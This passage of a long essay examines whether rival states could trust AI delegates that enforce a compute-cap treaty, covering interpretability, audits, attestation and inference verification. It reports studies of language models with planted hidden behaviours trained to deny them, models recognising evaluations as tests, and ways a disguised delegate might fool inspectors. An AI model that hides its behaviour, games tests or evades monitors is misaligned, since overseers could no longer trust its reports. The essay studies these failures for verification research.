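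The stakes in these experiments were also imaginary, whereas a government that misjudges a rival may lose a war. A government would put far more effort into finding loopholes than a model does when it writes a few dozen lines of code for points. The experiments can reveal ways a delegate might fail, but their cooperation rates do not estimate how often states would cooperate.

One such failure appeared in the stories based on Chicken. Both sides refused to give way in 6 per cent of cases without any commitment device, and in 38 per cent with binding commitments. Models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and they crashed because both sides had received the same assurance. Two delegates could fail in the same way if each learned that the other would hold back, but not that this depended on its own restraint.

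## Can a rival read a neural network well enough to rely on it?

The programs in those experiments were mostly a few dozen lines long, and a careful reader could follow them. A delegate for the training cap would probably contain a large neural network, because it would have to recognise applications that split or disguise an oversized run. Even if State A handed over every weight, State B might still not know which applications the network would approve.

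### What the weights reveal

If State B runs the network on one application, the result is as good as a proof for that application, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Assurance about all applications is much harder to get, because even a 100-character application written in an alphabet of 50 can take about 10¹⁷⁰ forms, too many to try. A proof would have to cover them in large groups by using some regularity in how the network reaches its answers, and nobody knows how to extract such a regularity from the weights of a large network. Researchers can prove limited properties of small networks, but usually not of large ones.

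A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. To prove that the network refuses every application that conceals an oversized run, someone would first have to define concealment exactly, and the delegate needs a network because no one can define it completely.

DupocBot, which cooperates only after finding a proof, would therefore break the cap against almost any delegate that relied on a large network. Levine points out that such programs draw an all-or-nothing distinction, while an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence. Logical induction is one theory of such confidence. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a share in the statement, and requires that no trader with limited computing power could exploit the prices for unlimited profit at limited risk. This sets a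 standard for how confidence should develop over time, but does not give a quick way to calculate a reliable probability for a claim about a particular network.

State B could rely on tests instead. If the network refuses all of 3,000 randomly chosen applications for oversized runs, State B can be 95 per cent confident that it would approve fewer than one in 1,000 applications of the same kind. But State A chooses the real applications, and it could submit one unlike any that State B tested. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if a delegate cannot tell real cases from test cases.

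Current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised alignment evaluations as tests, which made the results unreliable until researchers suppressed this awareness. The same problem undermines delegates that simulate each other, because the simulated delegate could also recognise that it is being tested.

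### What inspectors can find

State B could also study the network's inner workings using mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how models do it. They consider it unclear whether current methods can catch the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, such as deception.

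One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into "features" that ideally each stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues list several known problems with it, including features that change when researchers repeat the analysis from a different random starting point. So inspectors from two states could describe the same network differently even if both were honest.

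In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator finds a behaviour that researchers have planted in a language model. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

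With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examine or alter the network's internal activity did worse. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit, and a method meant to push the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. With these tools, the investigator learned little from access to the weights that it could not learn by feeding the model text.

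Results varied widely around these averages. Using only chat, the investigator identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had used documents describing it, the investigator found it in more than 80 per cent of audits with the best tool. When they had used example conversations, followed by the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the tool was little better than ordinary chat.

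Repeating the audit might not help much against a state that chooses its disguise with the known tools in mind, because a disguise that defeats one audit will often defeat the next. Five audits with a 58 per cent success rate would together miss only about 1 per cent of cheating delegates if their failures were independent.

Unlike the investigator in these tests, State B's inspectors would know what to look for, and they could use a stronger model than Haiku. However, every model in the study had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often an inspector would accuse an honest delegate.

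Models with planted behaviours may also be unrepresentative. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two other collections of such models and found that the training had damaged many of them, leaving some repeating themselves in ordinary conversation. In one collection, a simple tool for reading a network's internal activity worked better on models that kept more of their general ability, so tests on damaged models may understate what the tool can do. In other models, the training left unusually obvious traces, which would make detection look too easy.

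### How accurate does the reading have to be?

State B doesn't need certainty. Suppose its delegate keeps the cap unless it recognises State A's delegate as a cheat, and it recognises a cheat with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier, a cheating delegate earns State A 1 if State B's delegate catches it and 5 if not, or on average

5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q.

An honest delegate earns 3. Cheating therefore does not pay if *q* is at least one half.

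False alarms make honesty less rewarding. Suppose each delegate wrongly identifies an honest counterpart as a cheat with probability *f*, independently of the other, and then breaks the cap. An honest delegate can expect

3(1 − f)² + 5f(1 − f) + f² = 3 − f − f².

If each side has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, honesty earns 2.89, so *q* has to be at least about 0.53. That small change understates the damage to the agreement, because at least one of two honest delegates would break the cap 19 per cent of the time. Honesty still earns 2.89 partly because a state whose own delegate raises a false alarm may get 5.

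The reward for undetected cheating matters much more. If that reward is *T* and there are no false alarms, *q* has to be at least (T − 3)/(T − 1):

| Reward for undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 98% |

If State B's inspectors caught 58 per cent of cheats, the best average in *AuditBench*, they would deter cheating only while the reward stayed below about 5.8. A training run that could give State A a lasting military advantage might be worth far more than that. State A would also choose a disguise that is harder to detect than average.

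Penalties from outside the game would lower the required accuracy. If a state caught cheating also lost 50 through sanctions and damage to its reputation, deterring it from cheating for a reward of 100 would require a detection probability of about 65 per cent instead of 98. Inspection could reinforce older ways of making promises believable, as long as those penalties would still hurt the state after it had grown stronger.

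### Can a small error destroy a commitment?

These calculations assume that State B's delegate always responds to an alarm. A government that reads the delegate and then decides for itself what to do faces a further problem. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that when one player moves first and the other observes that move with even a slight error, the benefit of committing first disappears.

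Suppose State B's government wants to keep the cap if State A keeps it, while State A would gain by breaking it whatever State B does. State B reads State A's delegate correctly 99 per cent of the time. If State B is certain that State A has submitted an honest delegate, it will dismiss any reading to the contrary as an error, so State A can cheat safely. If neither state randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to break the cap.

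Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on excluding random choices. Huck and Müller (1998) work through a game with the same structure as this example in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. With a 1 per cent error rate, the game has an equilibrium in which State A submits an honest delegate 99 per cent of the time. Cheating is then as rare as a misreading, so half of all alarms are true. State B always trusts a favourable reading and acts on slightly more than half of the alarms, which is enough to keep State A almost entirely honest. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that in nearly all such games with more players, at least one equilibrium outcome of the error-free game survives when the errors are small.

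Huck and Müller also tested Bagwell's prediction on students, in a game where the second player sometimes received a false signal. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 first movers made the commitment when the chance of a false signal was 1 per cent, and 14 of 20 did so when it was 10 per cent. Experienced players behaved much more as Van Damme and Hurkens would expect than as Bagwell's result suggests.

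The cost of inspection can have a similar effect to errors. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a small amount to observe the first, the payoffs are the same as if it could not observe at all. A government that is sure its rival is honest has no reason to pay for an inspection, and a rival that expects this has no reason to be honest. The result changes when players are not perfectly rational, and it also depends on how the second player gets its information. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds that contests in which that player can buy a more or less precise signal have an equilibrium with randomised choices that fully preserves the value of commitment. Two states could also write regular inspections into their treaty, so that neither has to decide each time whether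 an inspection is worth the expense.

A delegate may avoid Bagwell's problem, which depends on State B deciding after the inspection whether to believe an alarm. If State B submits a delegate that breaks the cap after every alarm, State A cannot count on anyone dismissing the alarm as false.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Such a delegate may need little information about its rival. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each delegate a single number that measures how differently the two delegates make the decision at hand. Each delegate cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its state has chosen. They prove a folk theorem that for any outcome that gives each player more than its threat point, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium.

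In one of their examples, the payoffs are those of the cap game, except that undetected cheating earns 4 instead of 5. Each delegate sees the distance between the two thresholds plus its own random error between 0 and 1. If both states choose a threshold of 1, both delegates always keep the cap. If State A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the thresholds differ by 0.1. State A's delegate then breaks the cap 20 per cent of the time and State B's delegate 10 per cent, so State A's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

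With the usual, modestly higher reward of 5, State A's payoff would rise to 3.08 instead, and full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Under these threshold rules, each delegate could then be relied on to keep the cap at most two-thirds of the time, which gives each state about 2.56.

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma with this kind of signal. When two networks started from random weights and took turns adjusting to each other, all 26 attempts ended in roughly mutual defection. The researchers then tried first training each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. With this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and across all 28 the players achieved a little over half of the possible gain. The networks partly unlearned their initial cooperation once they began adjusting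 to each other.

A mediator could provide the similarity score, or the delegates could infer it from evidence that both states used the same code. Two networks could agree on a million routine applications and still treat oversized runs differently, so for the cap, the score would have to reflect how the delegates handle those runs.

### When each side learns only part of the truth

Duclaux and colleagues develop a more general theory of partial transparency. In their model, a delegate receives probabilities for what the other side's program might be, instead of the program itself. State B's delegate might learn, for example, that State A's program is DupocBot with probability 0.7 and a program that always defects with probability 0.3.

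Partial information about a rival's program is provably worthless if cheating leaves no trace in it. Suppose each state could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to its rival but takes whatever action the state prefers. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither state randomises its choice of program are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Knowing the size of a rival's network, its training method and its answers to a million tests does not help a state if a cheating network could match all of them.

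Partial information can be enough. Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs from their earlier simulations and varied how much a signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with before cooperating. Undetected cheating was again worth only 1 more than mutual cooperation.

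At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal about the programs' behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty. A signal about the similarity of their code had to remove only 7 per cent. At a caution of 0.8, the signal about behaviour had to remove 48 per cent, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

The researchers then repeated their population simulations with these signals. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels of transparency, and none did below them. Most of those below ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges of low transparency the population kept cycling. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof length described earlier. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

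State B may need to resolve more than 14 per cent of its uncertainty about a real delegate, because none of the eight programs was designed to imitate a cooperator. A hostile state could keep adding such imitations, and a signal that distinguishes eight known programs may not distinguish an honest network from its best imitation.

### Making a delegate easier to read

The states could reduce the problem by giving the network less to decide. The compute-cap delegate described earlier uses a network only to estimate the size of a run and leaves the rest to ordinary code. Its designers could use the network even less, because the number of chips, their top speed and the length of a run determine the run's maximum size. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second need at least about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ operations. While the agreement was in force, ordinary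 code could refuse any run whose maximum size was above the limit, without using the network.

The network would then only judge whether a run belonged with other runs. The code could let it add those runs' operations to the total but never subtract any. State B could check from the code alone that the delegate would refuse any single run declared above the limit. A dishonest network could still ignore the connection between several smaller runs. The code would also refuse some lawful runs, because chips rarely work at top speed throughout. This safeguard would depend on true figures for the chips and on the inspected delegate being the one in use.

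This design suits a numerical cap better than a treaty full of general terms. Leskelä doubts that dividing a capable agent into parts makes it much more trustworthy, because its reasoning in a complex world may not separate cleanly, and the agent could misuse a part that looks harmless. That objection applies strongly to a treaty-following agent that interprets the law and plans its own actions, but less to a delegate whose network answers one narrow question.

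The states could also train a network to be readable from the start. Barez and colleagues cover several such methods, including training in which most weights are zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. The usual objection is that this makes a network less capable. Leskelä discusses interpretability researchers' reply that many different models can usually perform the same task about equally well, and that some of them are likely to be understandable. Leskelä expects this to hold less well for general intelligence, especially under competition. The approach is more promising for a network that only has to recognise related training runs, and two governments could accept some loss of performance in return for a better inspection.

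Both states could also start from the same published model and fine-tune their own copies. State B would then mainly have to understand what State A had changed. Wang and colleagues run the original and modified models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, average the difference in their internal activity and translate it into words. If the fine-tuning was narrow, these words can reveal its subject, even though the passages are unrelated to that subject.

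State A could try to weaken those traces by averaging the modified model's weights with those of the original, a technique Wang and colleagues recommend for making test models more realistic. This could keep the model close to the original while preserving enough of the secret behaviour. But in their tests, one simple tool revealed hidden behaviours more easily in models that had stayed close to the original, so this disguise might not work against every inspector.

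Comparing two versions would also miss any flaw in the shared model. Both states would have to trust the model's origins, or at least believe that neither could exploit its flaws better than the other. But a common starting point would make a measure of similarity meaningful. Leskelä likewise suggests that AI systems may understand one another better when they share internal components.

### AI systems as inspectors

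More broadly, Leskelä suggests that AI systems may be no better at understanding each other than people are, and perhaps worse. People share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge one another, whereas AI systems may have been trained in very different ways. One system may be able to hide its intentions from another if it is more capable, or merely knows of a blind spot in the other. Leskelä also distinguishes interpreting a decision from predicting one. An inspector might correctly explain every answer a delegate has given and still fail to predict what it will do in a new conflict of interest.

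AI inspectors give good reason for more optimism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes human labour as the most pressing bottleneck in mechanistic interpretability, and AI inspectors could ease it. Thousands of copies could examine different parts of a network, invent tests and check one another's conclusions. Leskelä's comparison with the nematode, whose nervous system researchers have mapped but do not understand, is also too pessimistic in one respect. The map shows which cells connect but not how strongly each affects the others, so researchers cannot simulate the nervous system from the map alone. An inspector with a network's weights can run the network repeatedly, change any part and observe the effect. Each state could use its own inspector, so neither would have to trust the other's.

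The evidence so far supports only part of this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful clues when tested alone but did not help their AI investigator, which used them too little, could not separate the clues from the noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger investigator might overcome these problems, but State A could use an equally strong model to practise deceiving it. Much current monitoring also depends on the text that models write while reasoning, and Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding as a risk of interpretability. Such confidence could lead a government to give up its own large training runs while its rival continued.

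Leskelä thinks early AI systems might be poor at making believable commitments even if they are otherwise very capable. But if readable systems can make more profitable agreements, later ones may have a reason to redesign themselves so that others can understand them.

State A could submit its network's weights with an explanation of how the network reaches decisions, just as it could submit a hand-written program with a suggested proof. An honest state already has an incentive to make this explanation as clear as possible. State B's inspectors could test it with causal scrubbing, a method described in *Agentic Large Language Models*. They would replace parts of the network's computation in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then measure how much the network's performance drops. This would be easier than working out an explanation from scratch. But the test only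 measures performance on the cases the inspectors choose, so they could still miss a rare exception.

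## How could a rival know that the delegate it inspected is the one in charge?

Suppose State B has studied State A's delegate and is satisfied that it would enforce the training cap. State A could still put a different delegate in charge. To rule this out, State B needs evidence that the files on State A's machine are the ones it inspected, that the machine is running them, that the hardware accurately reports what it is running, and that the delegate's decisions control the data centres. If any of these conditions fails, State A may be able to break the cap even if the inspected delegate would have enforced it.

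### Matching the files

Comparing files is the easiest part. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight in a network produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. State B can therefore hash the delegate at the inspection and compare the result with the hash of whatever State A presents later. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest using several hash functions at once, so that a flaw in one would not matter.

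Two states can also use hashes like sealed envelopes when they submit their delegates. Each state publishes the hash of its delegate, and they exchange the files once both hashes are public. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the state can no longer pass off a different file as the original.

Hand-written code needs one more step, because inspectors read the text of the program, while the computer runs machine instructions that a compiler makes from that text. Compiling the same text twice can produce slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. In a reproducible build, developers remove this variation, so that anyone who compiles the same text with the same tools gets an identical file. State B can then compile the code it has read and check that the result has the same hash as the program on State A's machine.

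Many open-source projects already work this way. But the states would also have to examine the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a doctored compiler could insert a back door into the programs it compiles without leaving a trace in their source code. Neural network weights avoid this problem because they aren't compiled, but the software that runs them is.

### Asking the machine what it is running

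State A's machine may be running different software from the file that State B inspected. Attestation is evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software the machine is running. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before loading it, and a chip signs the hashes with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. State B can check the signature from abroad with the matching public key. It also sends a new random number each time for the chip to include in its reply, so State A cannot reuse an old reply. Harack and colleagues suggest repeating this check every few seconds, which would leave little time to alter the machine unnoticed.

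Some leading AI chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which also keeps a machine's owner from reading the data it processes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety evaluations without exposing either side's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using the technology to show that the model a government evaluates is the one a developer deploys, which is nearly the same task as checking a delegate.

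Attestation can't prove that a machine is running the inspected software if someone has stolen the signing key or tampered with the chip. With a stolen key, State A could run different software and still sign the hash of the inspected delegate, and the report would pass State B's checks.

Key theft is a realistic danger. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high security certification. They also cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper generation of AI chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. State A would own the building and could give its intelligence services months to work on the chip. Commercially available attestation therefore helps against ordinary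 intruders, but a rival state should not yet rely on it alone.

### Checking the answers

State B could check the delegate's answers instead. If it has the inspected weights and a permit application, it can run the network itself and see whether it gets the answer State A reported. This does not require trusting State A's hardware.

One difficulty is that a large network can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order may depend on the chip and on what else it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most likely next token every time.

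Their method separates this harmless noise from cheating. Language models write in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually choose each one partly at random. The verifier uses the same source of randomness as the provider, runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model, and measures how far each token falls short of the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the stated model from a compressed version with coarsely rounded weights. Karvonen and colleagues have released it as an addition to vLLM, a common program for running language models.

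A delegate that answers only "authorise" or "refuse" produces about one token per application, so this kind of evidence would build up slowly. But unlike most customers of AI companies, two states can agree on one type of chip and one version of the software. Karvonen and colleagues point out that special routines can then make the results exactly repeatable. State B would only have to rerun each application and compare the answers.

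State B should check the delegate's answer to every application. Suppose the delegate handles 1,000 a year and State B checks a random tenth. If State A falsifies ten answers, State B has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one. If State A falsifies only the answer for the one run it most wants, the chance falls to 10 per cent, far below the 50 per cent needed to deter cheating even with the modest payoffs used earlier. Spot checks suit frequent cheating, such as by a company that might cut corners every day. A permit office makes few enough decisions that State B could insist on checking them all before the permits take effect.

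Some checks that take less computation compare a compressed record of a network's internal activity with the record from a second run. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a match shows only that the text is consistent with the model. State A could write the word "authorise" itself, run the inspected network over it and submit a matching record. State B therefore also has to check that the network would have chosen that word.

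### Proofs that a model produced an answer

State A's computer could attach a short cryptographic proof that the stated model produced this answer from this application. State B could check the proof with much less work than running the network again. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights or the application.

These proofs take a lot of computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about half an hour for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a chatbot needs a new pass for every token. They consider such proofs impractical for commercial use. A delegate is an unusually favourable case, because it could give its answer in one pass, and an applicant planning a training run of several months can wait an afternoon. But a much larger network would take far longer.

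Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only part of the computation. The machine commits to every intermediate number. The verifier then picks an output and traces a random path back to the input, checking that each number on the path follows from those in the layer before. Checking isolated numbers at random works less well, because the differences between two models mostly appear in the later layers. In tests on image classifiers and the language model Llama 2, the method never accepted a model that behaved very differently from the stated one.

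That guarantee may not be enough for the training cap. State B has most to fear from a delegate that State A has altered to approve one disguised training run but that otherwise behaves exactly like the original. Anchuri and colleagues tested some attempts to forge a computation, and these failed, but the researchers do not prove that every such attempt would fail.

They also describe a procedure for two competing computers that would suit rival states better. Both states run the delegate on the same application. If their answers differ, a referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where the disagreement began, and so on. In a computation with a billion steps, the referee can find the first disputed step in about 30 comparisons and has to redo only that step. The procedure works as long as one of the two computers is honest, and each state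 can make sure its own computer is.

### Can rivals trust the same machine?

Separate computers work if both states are allowed to see the applications. If State A wants to keep them secret, the checks have to run on a machine that both sides trust, and such a machine is hard to build.

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to map such a chip without destroying it, since the available technique is to photograph a layer, strip it off and photograph the next. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so State B could take apart 50 chips, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the next one contains a back door. It could ask to watch the chips being designed and made, but this would expose closely guarded trade secrets.

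Older and simpler designs are more promising, because inspectors can photograph all the parts of a chip that has a single layer of large components. Such chips are too slow for training AI models, but a permit office could use one to run the delegate's hand-written rules, although the neural network would still need faster hardware. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software or a circuit meets its specification, could provide further assurance. Baker and colleagues described it in 2025 as labour-intensive, but AI agents have since taken over much of this kind of work, as they did for the proofs by Duclaux and colleagues.

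The states must also decide who handles the machine last. If State B tests it and then returns it, State A may tamper with it afterwards. If State B handles it last, State A has the same worry. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where both sides examine the hardware together, followed by continuous monitoring with cameras and other sensors. Some of the tools can be simple, such as glitter in an adhesive. It sets in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so inspectors can compare photographs to see whether anyone has replaced a part.

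### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear states have tried to build a computer that both sides trust for a much simpler task. An inspector can check whether a sealed container holds a warhead component by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. A device called an information barrier therefore takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the light.

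The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, and a Russian laboratory later built another. The devices tested for properties such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether it held more than an agreed amount. The measurements worked, and the devices kept the details hidden. But no arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

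Trust in the electronics was one of the main obstacles to warhead inspection. A host will not normally let foreign equipment leave the country after it has been near a warhead, because it might have recorded something, and an inspector will not readily trust equipment that the host supplied. The two sides can build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random to take home and dismantle, but the inspector can't dismantle the device that measured the warhead, because it has to stay behind.

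Britain and Norway, which began working together on warhead verification in 2007, responded by jointly designing a simple information barrier. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, two physicists working on disarmament, presented a device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that was also used in the Apple II home computer. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under a microscope, and its designers are unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections decades later.

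A chip of that kind could probably run the hand-written part of a compute-cap delegate, but not a network with billions of weights, because the 6502 can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory. This is another reason to leave as few decisions as possible to the network. The precedent also suggests that joint design should begin long before the result is needed for a treaty.

### Making the decision count

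Even if State B can trust the machine and the delegate running on it, the delegate's answer might not control what State A's data centres do. This is the problem of Clifton's robots, whose programs may not control which button they press.

One remedy is to make the chips depend on the delegate. Under a licensing scheme, an AI chip works at full speed only while it has a signed licence that expires after a set time. If the delegate held the only signing key, a data centre could not complete a large run without the delegate's approval. Intel already sells processors with features that a licence unlocks. Harack and colleagues stress that State A could operate the licensing system itself, as long as State B could see what it did. State B would then be unable to turn off State A's computers.

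But such a lock is useful only if State A cannot bypass it. Baker and colleagues consider making AI chips tamper-proof a major unsolved problem, and chips already in use would need to be replaced or enclosed in secure housings. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Alternatively, State B could compare the delegate's permits with what the data centres appear to be doing. Devices on the network cables could record samples of the traffic between chips, and power meters could show whether the chips were working harder than the permitted runs required. Such measurements are imprecise. Suppose State A has declared two million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and State B can use the measurements to account for 95 per cent of their work. The remaining 5 per cent is the work of 100,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in about four months, as in the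 earlier calculation.

Estimates differ on when all this could be ready. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside the chips would take several years to design and bring into wide use. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues more cautiously expect that a determined state could get around both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research, though they think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

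### The mechanism and its surroundings

All the checks so far concern the mechanism, sometimes called the kernel, which here means the delegate, its machine and its connection to the data centres. State B also needs to trust the context, which is everything outside the kernel that must be true for the kernel's reports to mean what they seem to mean. Engineers can take the kernel apart and test it, but trust in the context depends on much looser evidence about what else the other state might be doing.

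Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They could be nearly certain about what came out of that factory, but they could not learn from watching its gate whether another factory was making the same missiles.

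In the compute-cap example, even a perfect check of the declared delegate would not reveal an undeclared data centre, where nobody applies for permits. A rational cheat will use whichever route is least likely to be detected. If State B would catch a substituted delegate 99 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time, State A will build the data centre, because with the payoffs used earlier it can expect 5 − 4 × 0.4 = 3.4, compared with 3 for complying, however good the attestation is.

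Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both declared and hidden computing.

| Layer | How it could reveal a breach of the cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | A capable state could probably defeat current versions |
| Devices on network cables | Traffic between chips does not match the permitted runs | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
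| Power meters and other sensors | Chips do more work than the permits explain | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports a secret run | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Employees give inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a hidden site | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

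The three layers that rely on people and intelligence gathering are closest to ready. Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. Google's paper on its first Gemini models, for example, listed 1,254 contributors. Having many witnesses will offer less protection as AI does more of the engineering, although people still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Scher and Thiergart propose finding hidden sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and later check samples to confirm they are still where their owners say. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace. State B could also look for unexplained electricity use or rely on satellites and other intelligence. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten clauses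 that forbid interference with this kind of monitoring appear in agreements between two states, which is encouraging for a bilateral cap.

State B would not have to find every missing chip. A hidden site with 5,000 of the chips described above would need more than six years to reach the limit, even at top speed. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may allow many sites of that size to work on a single model. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, so State B would have to count chips accurately enough to notice that many missing, wherever State A had put them.

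## What stops a state from retraining, replacing or overruling its delegate?

Even if State B understands State A's delegate and has good evidence that this delegate issues the permits, State A's government still owns the machine and the weights. It could retrain the delegate, replace it or order the data centres to ignore it. If it promises not to, State B has to rely on the word of a sovereign government, which the delegate was meant to make unnecessary. A second delegate to guard the first would not help, because the government could replace that one too.

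According to this argument, a state that can replace its agent has committed itself to nothing. Economists have studied the same problem with human agents such as managers, lawyers and negotiators. Their results largely support the argument, but they also show what an agent needs in order to bind whoever appointed it.

### Agents as commitments

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a house that is worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows it. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent commits the board because his instructions are hard to change and the seller can see this. The instructions don't have to be permanent, because the seller has to decide before the board can meet again and raise the limit.

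Schelling's buyer uses the agent to get a better price, but agents can also support cooperation. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which each player hires an agent under a publicly known contract. It shows that any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual compliance with the training cap is Pareto optimal. The result is stronger in one way than Tennenholtz's theorem, under which mutual defection always remains possible.

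Secret contracts are much weaker commitments. Katz (1991) finds in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain conditions, they leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. If those conditions hold, a delegate that State A can secretly re-instruct does nothing to support the cap, because both states would still break it.

The conditions are that everyone knows some contract would fully solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the agent and its employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A contract that a company writes only to motivate its manager may then commit the manager as a side effect. Something similar could happen if State A needed its permit delegate to control State A's own companies. Removing the delegate would harm State A at home, and State B could know this without reading any code.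 But a government that can retrain its agent at will seems closer to meeting Katz's conditions than a company that has to motivate a person.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other cases in which hidden delegation helps. Whether it helps depends partly on whether the game may repeat and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

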